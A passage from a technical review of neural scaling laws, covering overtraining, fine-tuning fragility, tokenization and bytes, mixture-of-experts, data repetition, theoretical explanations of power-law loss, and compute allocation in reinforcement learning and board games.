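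The balance condition also gives the amount of use that would justify such a ratio. With the refitted constants, Llama 3 70B has the cheapest split if it serves about 65 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model if it serves about 190 trillion. If each operation costs 50 times as much in generation as in training, the figures drop to 1.3 and 3.8 trillion generated tokens. These are rough estimates, since Meta used different text and a different tokenizer from DeepMind, but they suggest that the long training runs are reasonable for widely used models.

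They also depend on a formula that researchers fitted mostly to runs with under 100 tokens per parameter. To test longer runs, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest size and at up to 1,000 for some larger ones. But it fell more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicted when fitted only to the shorter runs, and no set of constants matched the longest runs of the smallest model. The true savings from long training are therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

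Some developers also sample many answers to each question, which increases the compute used per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) jointly optimizes model size, training tokens and the number of samples. A smaller model can generate more samples for the same compute, which again favours training well past the Chinchilla ratio.

### Does long training make a model harder to adapt?

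Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that too much pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks.

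This effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models had only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so it is unclear whether their larger size prevented the effect or they had not been trained for long enough to show it.

In a controlled experiment with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed strength to the trained parameters. The more text a model had been trained on, the more the noise hurt its performance. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Eventually this growing fragility outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

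Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the main cause is learning rate decay, not the token count alone. Two of the public models they examined had trained at a constant rate for most of the run and lowered it only near the end. In both, sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

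This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiment, every model's learning rate ended at zero, yet the models trained for longer were more fragile. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so that result does not rule out the newer explanation.

Either way, developers can reduce the harm. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models to the same training loss at different learning rates, and lower rates preserved more of the models' general ability. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, also helps. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter. A weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. A developer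 who plans to fine-tune should therefore not choose training settings by pretraining loss alone.

### Bytes instead of tokens

The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. One with a larger vocabulary packs more bytes into each token, where a byte stores one ordinary English letter. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best ratio of training data to parameters stays constant when data is measured in tokens or when it is measured in bytes.

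They trained 988 models of a kind that reads bytes and groups them internally, so the researchers could set the average group anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the vocabulary. Longer groups mean fewer processing steps for the same text:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × bytes of text / bytes per token

Doubling the bytes per token therefore halves the compute needed to train the same model on the same text. The best amount of text in bytes grew as bytes per token to the power 0.48, and the best model size grew as bytes per token to the power 0.52. The developer should therefore split the savings about equally between more text and a larger model, which keeps the number of bytes per parameter nearly constant. For English, that number was about 60. If tokens were the right unit, the best model size would stay the same and the developer should spend all of the savings on twice as much text.

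Another 320 models with conventional tokenizers gave similar results. The best number of tokens per parameter is then 60 divided by the bytes per token:

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter | Tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 | 59 billion |
| Llama 3 tokenizer, 90% of vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 16 | 16 billion |
| Llama 3 tokenizer | 4.57 | 13 | 13 billion |
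| SuperBPE, which allows multi-word tokens | 6.16 | 10 | 10 billion |

Even with the ordinary tokenizer, the ratio is 13 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and it would be lower still if Limisiewicz and colleagues had counted embedding parameters. However, 13 is close to the 14 to 16 that Porian and colleagues found after their corrections. The proportionality between bytes and parameters is more useful than the specific value of 60 bytes per parameter. A developer who has a good ratio for one tokenizer should keep the bytes per parameter the same when switching to another.

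Limisiewicz and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every model, from 50 million parameters to almost 7 billion. The dispute over the 2020 scaling study showed that small models need their own settings, so better tuning could shift these exponents somewhat.

### Denser and cleaner text

Bytes are not a perfect unit either. Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a meaningless byte between every pair of English bytes, which doubled the size of the text without adding any information. The best ratio rose from 62 bytes per parameter to 91, about halfway between the 62 expected if only bytes mattered and the 124 expected if only information mattered.

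Real languages show a similar but looser pattern. Russian needs about twice as many bytes as English to express the same content, and its best ratio was 96 bytes per parameter. Hindi needs 2.6 times as many bytes as English and had almost the same ratio as Russian, 95. Vietnamese needs 1.4 times as many, but its ratio of 61 was no higher than English's.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore lower when the text is denser with information. Text quality should matter in the same way. In the Chinchilla formula, B is smaller for text from which a model learns more per token, and a smaller B lowers the best ratio, so a developer who filters out junk should put more of the compute budget into model size. If filtering also changes the exponent β, the size of this shift will depend on the budget.

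### What counts as N in a sparse model?

Unlike a dense transformer, a mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Its total parameters therefore outnumber its active parameters, the ones that process any given token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) estimates training compute as 6 operations per active parameter per token, excluding embeddings.

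The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, and trains on 1 trillion tokens. It has 100 tokens per active parameter but only 10 per total parameter. Compared with a ratio of 20, it looks overtrained if we count only active parameters and undertrained if we count all of them.

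*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a formula that includes total parameters and sparsity:

L = E + A / N_total^α + B / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + j / ((1 − S)^δ × N_total^γ)

Here S measures sparsity and is zero for a dense model. The last two terms describe the effect of using only part of the network for each token, an effect that may differ between small and large models. At every budget tested, greater sparsity raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss.

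Compute depends on active parameters times tokens, so a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens with the same compute. Cutting the active parameters by 10% allows 11% more tokens and raises the ratio of tokens to active parameters by 23%. A sparse model should therefore train on more tokens per active parameter than a dense one with the same compute, and the gap should widen as the model becomes sparser.

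The best degree of sparsity may also change with scale. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent and the University of Macau, finds that the best share of active parameters shrinks as total size grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) recommends growing data and active parameters together, and concludes that adding experts mainly changes the constants in the law, not the exponents. If so, each sparse design could have its own stable ratio, but there would be no reason to expect it to be 20.

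### When the text runs out

A developer with too little text can train on it for several epochs, or complete passes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the repeated passes help, using more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

They assumed that every pass teaches a fixed fraction of what the one before it taught. The total is then a geometric series, which they approximated as

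D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−r / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and r is the number of epochs after the first. D_eff, the effective data, is the amount of new text that would have been equally useful, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. When r is small, D_eff is close to the number of tokens processed. As r grows, D_eff approaches U × (1 + R*), so repetition can never help more than R* × U additional tokens of new text would.

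Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at about 15. At that value, each epoch is worth about 6% less than the one before, and four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text. A few repeats also did little harm in their largest test, where a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

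"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" found that extra parameters, like extra epochs, bring diminishing returns, and that the returns from parameters shrink faster. When text is scarce, new compute should therefore go slightly more to epochs than to parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla split would give, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss.

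This formula has a single R* for all models and datasets. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let it vary. Their law, published in July 2026, keeps the same exponential form but sets

R* = K × (U / N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41, with ln K = 10.93

With no repeats, this is the ordinary Chinchilla law. With unlimited repeats, it gives the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach on a given stock of text. Between those limits, more epochs still help. Once repeats lose their value, only new text will lower the loss, and once text is plentiful, only a larger model will. Letting R* vary instead of holding it constant reduced the prediction error by about 40%.

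By this law, repetition is worth less for larger models at a fixed ratio of text to parameters, and less when there is more text per parameter. But multiplying out the formula shows that R* is proportional to U^−0.42 × N^0.01. The two effects of model size almost cancel, so for a fixed stock of text, model size hardly matters. For a 300-million-parameter model, the two laws value repetition as follows, in epochs of new text:

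| Epochs | 2023 law | 2026 law, 1 billion unique tokens | 2026 law, 30 billion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 12.3 | 3.7 |

The laws nearly agree when the stock of training text is small, but the gap between them becomes wide when it is large. Qin and colleagues conclude that the popular limit of four epochs suits only models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models or more text call for fewer epochs. This is an extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million parameters. Their law also fits loosely, with a typical error of 3.5% of the loss on runs that repeated data. When they fitted it to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the rest, the error was about 8%.

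### One billion tokens, worked through

Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens and cannot get more. With a single epoch, the 20-to-1 rule gives a model of 50 million parameters, which takes 3 × 10^17 FLOPs to train. A developer with more compute than that has to decide how large to make the model and how many times to train it on the same text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, worked out this case from a grid of runs with models of 23 to 361 million parameters. They compared each repeated run with one that used the same compute on entirely new text. The extra loss from repetition was

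extra loss = 0.0203 × (r × N / U)^1.07 bits per byte

where N includes embeddings. The harm grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks with the amount of unique text per parameter. They added this penalty to a Chinchilla formula fitted to their single-epoch runs and found the best split at each budget.

Model size and epochs should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. The lowest loss comes at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, which takes about 10^19 FLOPs, 33 times the compute of the single-epoch run. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss however the developer divides it between the two.

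This model has only 3.4 unique tokens per parameter, but it processes 19 tokens per parameter counting repeats. In this data, the best ratio was about 25 for new text and fell only to between 16 and 24 when text was repeated. So a ratio near 20 still works reasonably well when text is scarce, provided that D counts every token processed.

The July law instead predicts that, for a 300-million-parameter model on the same stock, going from 5.6 to 16 epochs would lower the loss by another quarter of a nat. It cannot represent harm from repetition, because the value it gives a repeated token cannot drop below zero. Yet about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended worse than a single epoch on the same text.

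Much of this disagreement may come from how the teams trained. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, trying values up to 16 times the usual 0.1, while Chai and Xiong used none. Weight decay limits overfitting, so a developer who uses it heavily can probably repeat text more than 5.6 times before the loss rises.

Chai and Xiong find that repeated data keeps more of its value when a model trains on more tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues find the opposite. Chai and Xiong read the value of a repeat directly from measured single-epoch runs, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted curve. Where that curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss produces a large error in the estimate of effective data. When Chai and Xiong applied the indirect method to their own runs, the trend disappeared, which is a good reason to prefer the direct measurement.

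Their experiments also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. A larger model needs fewer epochs only if the dataset does not grow with it. With the dataset fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, it stayed near four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

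Both 2026 laws overstate the harm from repeating data in the 8.7-billion-parameter run from 2023, where four epochs raised the loss by 0.5%. The July law predicts an increase of about 2%, and Chai and Xiong's formula predicts between 1% and 2% if the loss was near 0.8 bits per byte. Both extrapolate from much smaller models and different text. For large models, the measured result is the better guide to the effect of a few epochs, but it is little help in predicting the effect of ten or twenty.

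How the developer repeats the text matters too. Chai and Xiong found that showing a model each portion of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats across epochs. Repetition also became harmful sooner for code than for prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was well past its best loss, while one trained on books was not. Before repeating text many times, a developer can look for substitutes. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of data, even for natural-language tasks. Qin and colleagues had another model paraphrase the text, which worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters but worse above about 190 million at the Chinchilla ratio.

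## Why would loss follow a power law at all?

In the Chinchilla formula, equal loss exponents for parameters and tokens (α and β) give an even split, with an allocation exponent a of 0.5. A theory that explained the exponents could show whether a near-even split is peculiar to text or likely in other kinds of training. Researchers have proposed several such theories, which imply different splits.

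### Filling in a smooth surface

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, assume that data lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with d dimensions, where d is usually much smaller than the number of values that describe each example. The network has to guess what happens between the examples it has seen. Halving the gaps takes 2^d times as many examples, so the typical gap shrinks as D^(−1/d). For a network that approximates a smooth function by joining up flat pieces, the loss falls as roughly the fourth power of the gap:

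L − E ∝ D^(−4/d)

The same reasoning applies to parameters when data are unlimited. A network with N parameters can divide the surface into about N pieces, so its loss above the floor falls as N^(−4/d). This exponent equals the one for data, so the dimension cancels and a = 0.5. Bahri and colleagues also derive the equality of the exponents from a symmetry in linear models, where exchanging the roles of the model's features and the training examples turns one loss formula into the other.

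In experiments where one network generated the data for another, the exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was less clear on real image datasets. An exponent of 0.35, as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, would correspond to about 11 dimensions.

These exponents apply to whichever resource is scarce. If a small model has plenty of data, more data only removes sampling noise, and the loss approaches its limit as 1/D. The loss of a very wide network trained on a small dataset approaches its limit as 1/width. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling, and the surface-filling kind resolution-limited scaling. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that both occur at once, variance-limited scaling for the plentiful resource and resolution-limited scaling for the scarce one. A fitted exponent can therefore depend on which resource was scarce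 in the runs.

The argument for an even split relies on a data exponent that Bahri and colleagues derived for networks that are much larger than their datasets and are trained until they fit every example. That derivation doesn't cover compute-optimal language models, which train on about 20 tokens per parameter, most of them only once.

### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume instead that a network learns separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, and that it either has a skill or lacks it. They rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and assume that the share of tokens needing skill k is

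p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token needs one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on that token by Δ. A network that has learned the n most useful skills still pays for all the others:

L − E = Δ × Σ p_k over k > n ≈ Δ / ζ(α+1) × ∫ k^−(α+1) dk from n to infinity = Δ / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

Each skill arrives suddenly, but the average over many skills is a smooth power law.

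If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A dataset of D tokens contains about D × p_n examples of skill n, so the last skill learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the data exponent is

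β = α / (α + 1)

The split follows directly. Parameters and data each limit the number of skills, so a developer wastes nothing when both allow the same n. N then grows as n, D as n^(α+1) and compute as n^(α+2), so

a = 1 / (α + 2)

This exponent on compute is always below 0.5. When α is 0.35, it is 0.43, and the best number of tokens per parameter rises by about 40% for every tenfold increase in compute. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent α of only 0.083 on the Pythia models, which would give 0.48, but they fitted α without a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor cut the parameter exponent nearly in half.

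The measured exponents do not support the predicted relation. Michaud and colleagues noted that the original Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, were slightly closer to the predicted relation than to being equal. But Besiroglu and colleagues later refit the exponents and got α = 0.348 and β = 0.37, whereas the theory predicts a β of 0.26 for that α.

The theory also predicts the wrong exponent for a dataset built to satisfy its assumptions. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 had an odd sum. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly, as predicted. In single-pass training, however, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because rare tasks took less extra time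 to learn than expected. If the parameter exponent was close to the intended 0.4, a would be about 0.53 instead of 0.42, which is above an even split of 0.5 rather than below it.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the number learned is proportional to the number of steps. The exponents for parameters and steps are then equal, which brings a back to 0.5. A small change in how skills are learned therefore changes the predicted split.

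Evidence for such skills in real language models is thin. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change a small model's parameters, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, a difference within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2. They found that loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests either that most tokens need many skills or that learning is gradual.

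### A model with several answers

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically. It trains on unlimited fresh data with a squared-error loss. Two numbers describe the problem. The size of the data's jth component is j^−g, and its weight in the correct answer is j^−h. (The paper calls these exponents α and β, but they are not the loss exponents.)

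The loss has up to four parts: one from too little training time, one from too few parameters, one from noise in the updates, and one from the way the model mixes components together, which depends on both size and time. The best split depends on which parts dominate. The main cases are:

| Phase | Range | What the best split balances | Allocation exponent a | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | g above 0.5, h below 0.5 | Time and size | 1 / (2g + 1) | 0.42 at g = 0.7, h = 0.3 |
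| II | g above h, both above 0.5 | Time and mixing | h / (g + h) | 0.46 at g = 0.7, h = 0.6 |
| III | h above g, both above 0.5 | Noise and mixing | 0.5 | 0.5 at g = 0.7, h = 1.2 |
| IVa | g from 0.29 to 0.5, h above 0.5 | Noise and size | 0.5 | 0.5 at g = 0.4, h = 0.7 |
| IVb | g from 0.25 to 0.29, h above 0.5 | Time and noise | (h − g) / (2h − g − 2gh) | 0.58 at g = 0.28, h = 0.7 |

An exponent of 0.5 covers a large part of the range, and Paquette and colleagues regard this as theoretical confirmation of the Chinchilla result. The confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because other values are equally valid solutions of the same model and no one has established where a transformer trained on text belongs in the table. A formula with only a size term and a time term, like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, gives the right optimum only in phase Ia, where a is below 0.5.

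Where noise helps set the optimum, a different training algorithm could change the exponent. Measured exponents can also mislead, because in Paquette and colleagues' experiments they were still drifting toward their theoretical values with a full day of computing on one A100 processor. Near the boundaries between phases, this drift can continue for an extremely long time.

### A power law from data that contain none

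The quantization model and the solvable model both assume a power law in the data. In January 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law without one. They built a random graph of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked. At each step, a walker moved to one of the current node's neighbours, chosen with equal probability. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node, as a language model predicts the next token.

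The graph and the walks contain no power law. Most nodes have close to the average of 13 links, and the dependence of the walker's position on its earlier positions decays exponentially. Yet the loss fell as a power law above a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power-law fits had a squared error about 7 times smaller than exponential fits for parameters, and 24 times smaller for data.

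Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. They generated sequences from a table of how often one token follows another in real text, then from small transformers trained on text, and finally used the text itself. The last column below gives a = β / (α + β) calculated from their average exponents, so it is only a rough guide.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Implied a |
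|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Table of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| One-layer transformer's output | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Two-layer transformer's output | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

These results remove one argument for the data-based theories. The loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none, so a power law in the loss is not evidence of one in the data. The theories could still be right about text, which does contain power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws might develop inside the network during training and produce the one in the loss. The manifold theory has a different problem, because a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious smooth surface to fill.

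The experiment has limits too. Fitting better than an exponential curve is only weak evidence for a power law. Counting how often each node follows another would give an error that falls as 1/D, so we should expect some power-law behaviour, though the transformers' data exponents were clearly below 1. The random-graph results also depended on careful searches for training settings. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that ideal training at every size might remove the power law in parameters, because training often fails to find good solutions that small models could represent.

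Training methods also matter for the split. The text row comes from models trained with maximal update parameterization, which adjusts initial values and learning rates to a network's width. A direct estimate for those models gives a = 0.42. The same group had found a nearly even split with standard training, although those runs also used longer contexts and larger batches.

### The case against adding the two penalties

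Barkeshli and colleagues also argue against the additive formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. They say it has no theoretical basis and conflicts with solvable models such as the one Paquette and colleagues studied. It also assumes one data exponent for all model sizes, but when they fitted the Chinchilla runs separately at each size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

As a replacement, they propose a small neural network trained to predict loss from N and D. On Chinchilla runs held out of the fit, the network cut the squared error by nearly half. On their own runs, the additive formula's error was 30 to 40 times larger than the network's. But these tests only measure predictions between known runs, and there is no particular reason to expect a flexible network to be accurate far beyond them, where developers most need a prediction.

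The choice between the network and the additive formula made little difference to the split. On the Chinchilla data, the network gave an allocation exponent of 0.48 and the formula gave 0.51. The objection matters more for predicting loss, where the Skaling law is a less drastic remedy.

### Fixed exponents or exponents set by the data?

Liu and Gore attribute the power laws to the network and its loss function rather than the data. A language model uses the softmax function to turn its scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, the updates shrink as the model approaches those probabilities, and the loss falls in proportion to training time to the power −1/3. In single-pass training, the number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to time, so β is also one third.

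The argument for parameters is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference falls as 1/width. Errors also average out across layers, which adds a term that falls as 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, each is proportional to N^(1/3), so α is also one third and the split is even. The choice of data affects only the constants.

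When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary, four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker, because the Pythia models cover a narrow range of shapes. The random-graph exponents do not refute the theory, because the theory requires concentrated probabilities and the walker's 13 possible moves are equally likely.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, reach the opposite conclusion about data. In their theory, more training text lets a model detect weaker correlations and so use words from further back. They measured how fast correlations fade with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with more context. For a collection of simple stories, these exponents were 0.88 and 0.325, giving a predicted data exponent of 0.325 / (2 × 0.88),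 or about 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the losses of trained models, with no constant fitted to those losses.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit with adjustable constants, but the tests involved only a few tens of tokens of useful context. Liu and Gore suggest that such data-dependent exponents describe early training and that the exponent later becomes one third. Cagnetta and colleagues give no parameter exponent, so their theory does not predict the split.

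### What carries over to other data

The manifold theory gives the broadest reason to expect an exponent of 0.5 outside text, because the loss exponents change together as the dimension of the data changes. Liu and Gore's theory also gives 0.5 for other data if the network uses softmax to predict concentrated probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee 0.5 for a network trained to predict a number with squared error.

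In the other theories, the split depends on the problem. In the quantization model it depends on how quickly skills become rare, and in the solvable model on the phase.

An even split could fail for models of molecules. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data, which would give an allocation exponent of 0.35 in the additive formula. The paper interprets the parameter exponent of 1 as variance-limited scaling, meaning that parameters were already plentiful. If so, the result doesn't contradict the manifold theory, which predicts equal exponents only when each resource is scarce as its exponent is measured. However, Bahri and colleagues predict an exponent of 1 in parameters only for linear models. For deep networks, they predict an exponent of 1 in width, which would be about 0.5 in parameters.

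Both theories that favour 0.5 also assume a fixed source of data. A reinforcement learner doesn't have one, so neither theory establishes what the exponent should be in games, and researchers have had to measure it.

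## Does the law survive when the data are game transitions?

The fits made for text do not carry over directly to games. Cross-entropy loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but return rises quickly or slowly depending on how the game awards points, so a curve fitted to return would partly describe the scoring rules. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) illustrate this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* with StarPilot, a shooting game in which an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. The agent must learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but it needs little further skill to average 15 or 20.

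Skill improves smoothly when it is measured in units of compute. A law much like the one for text then fits several kinds of task, but the best split between parameters and data varies from task to task and is hard to measure precisely. Researchers who studied board games had already found another smooth measure, the Elo rating system used for chess players.

### Ratings in board games

The Elo system gives each player a rating r, chosen so that rating differences predict results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, player A's expected score against player B is

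1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. We can write a player's rating as 400 × log10(s), where s is the player's strength, and A's expected score against B is then s_A / (s_A + s_B). If Elo rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, strength is a power law in compute. Elo relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. This is false in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings don't predict who wins.

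In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect their own two sides of the board. The agents learned with AlphaZero, an algorithm that needs no human games. At each move, the network guides a search through possible continuations, and the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains on the resulting games, which improves both the network and its later searches.

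On boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the best Elo for a given amount of compute rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, until play was perfect. Enlarging the board by one row and column lowered the Elo reached with a given amount of compute by about 430 points, so perfect play took about 7 times as much compute. Curves fitted to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank as Jones added more board sizes to the fit.

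Jones noted that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, as it would if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. *When Agents Slow Down* points out that tenfold compute adds exactly 400 Elo in that toy game. In Hex it adds a little more, 500 Elo, which gives an agent with twice the compute about 70% of the wins. Jones thought the resemblance might be a coincidence and wanted to see other games. Later results from Connect Four and Pentago support that caution. In those games, tenfold compute adds only about 220 Elo, and an agent with twice the compute has an expected score of 59%.

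Neumann and Gros (2022) reported those results in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, where they also asked how large the network should be. They trained AlphaZero agents with hidden layers of 4 to 256 units, repeating each set-up six times. When training was long enough not to limit the agents, strength grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. For the best agent at each compute budget, strength grew as C^0.55 in both games.

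The allocation exponent follows from these two exponents. If the best agent for a budget always reaches the same fraction of the strength its network could reach with unlimited training, then N^0.88 must grow as fast as C^0.55. So N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), an exponent of 0.62 for Connect Four, and the same division gives 0.63 for Pentago. The sizes of the best agents followed this slope. With ten times the compute, the network should then be about 4.3 times as large and train on 2.3 times as many positions.

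Compute here is not quite the same quantity as in text, because Neumann and Gros left the learning steps out of C. Nearly all the compute went into generating data, since the agents examined up to 300 continuations before each move and the networks made about 2,000 predictions for every backward pass. Neumann and Gros also kept most training settings at their defaults for every network size, and they warn that tuning could change their exponents as it changed those of Kaplan and colleagues. In text, better tuning lowered the exponent, so 0.63 may be too high.

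Larger networks also don't always play better. In Oware, a game played with seeds and pits, Elo rose with network size and then fell. The fitted exponent of 0.49 for that game is unreliable, because the largest agents trained badly and the others had not finished improving. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a reason. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in the training data. The larger networks became more accurate on these positions and less accurate on early ones, which matter more for winning. Anyone following an allocation law fitted to the smaller networks would keep increasing network size past the point where it helps.

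The same paper tested the theory of Michaud and colleagues that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. Consistent with this, Connect Four agents were most accurate on the positions they met most often, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search. But accuracy declined gradually as positions became rarer, with no sharp line between learned and unlearned ones.

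Loss could not have replaced Elo in this work. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four agents on positions labelled by a program that plays perfectly. As the networks grew, their error in predicting the winner fell slightly and then rose, even though the larger agents won more games. Part of the reason may be that the test positions came from random play, and strong players seldom reach such positions.

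### Measuring skill in compute

An agent in a single-player game has no opponents to be rated against, so Hilton and colleagues defined its intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train any model in the same family to the same average return. For example, if averaging 10 points in StarPilot takes at least 10^15 FLOPs of training, every agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOPs, even if its own training took five times as much.

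This stretches the return scale where points are expensive to gain and compresses it where they are cheap. For the best model size at each budget, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so the straight line between the two is not a discovery. What the data can confirm or refute is whether one formula describes models of every size, including those that are too large or too small for their budgets. The formula is

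I^(−b) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

where I is intrinsic performance and E is the number of transitions. (This E has nothing to do with the irreducible loss E in the Chinchilla formula. Hilton and colleagues write β for the exponent b, which is not the Chinchilla data exponent either.) The first term is a penalty for a small network and the second a penalty for little experience. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same form for model size and training steps, with loss in place of I^(−b).

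To find the best model size, choose units in which a run's compute is C = N × E, leaving out the cost of running the game for now. The algebra is the same as for the Chinchilla formula, and the best split is where

α_N × (N_c / N)^α_N = α_E × (E_c / E)^α_E

Replacing E with C / N and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(1 / (1 + α_N / α_E))

The exponent equals α_E / (α_N + α_E), which has the same form as β / (α + β) for text. For the hard version of StarPilot, α_N is 0.453 and α_E is 0.533, so the best model size grows as C^0.54.

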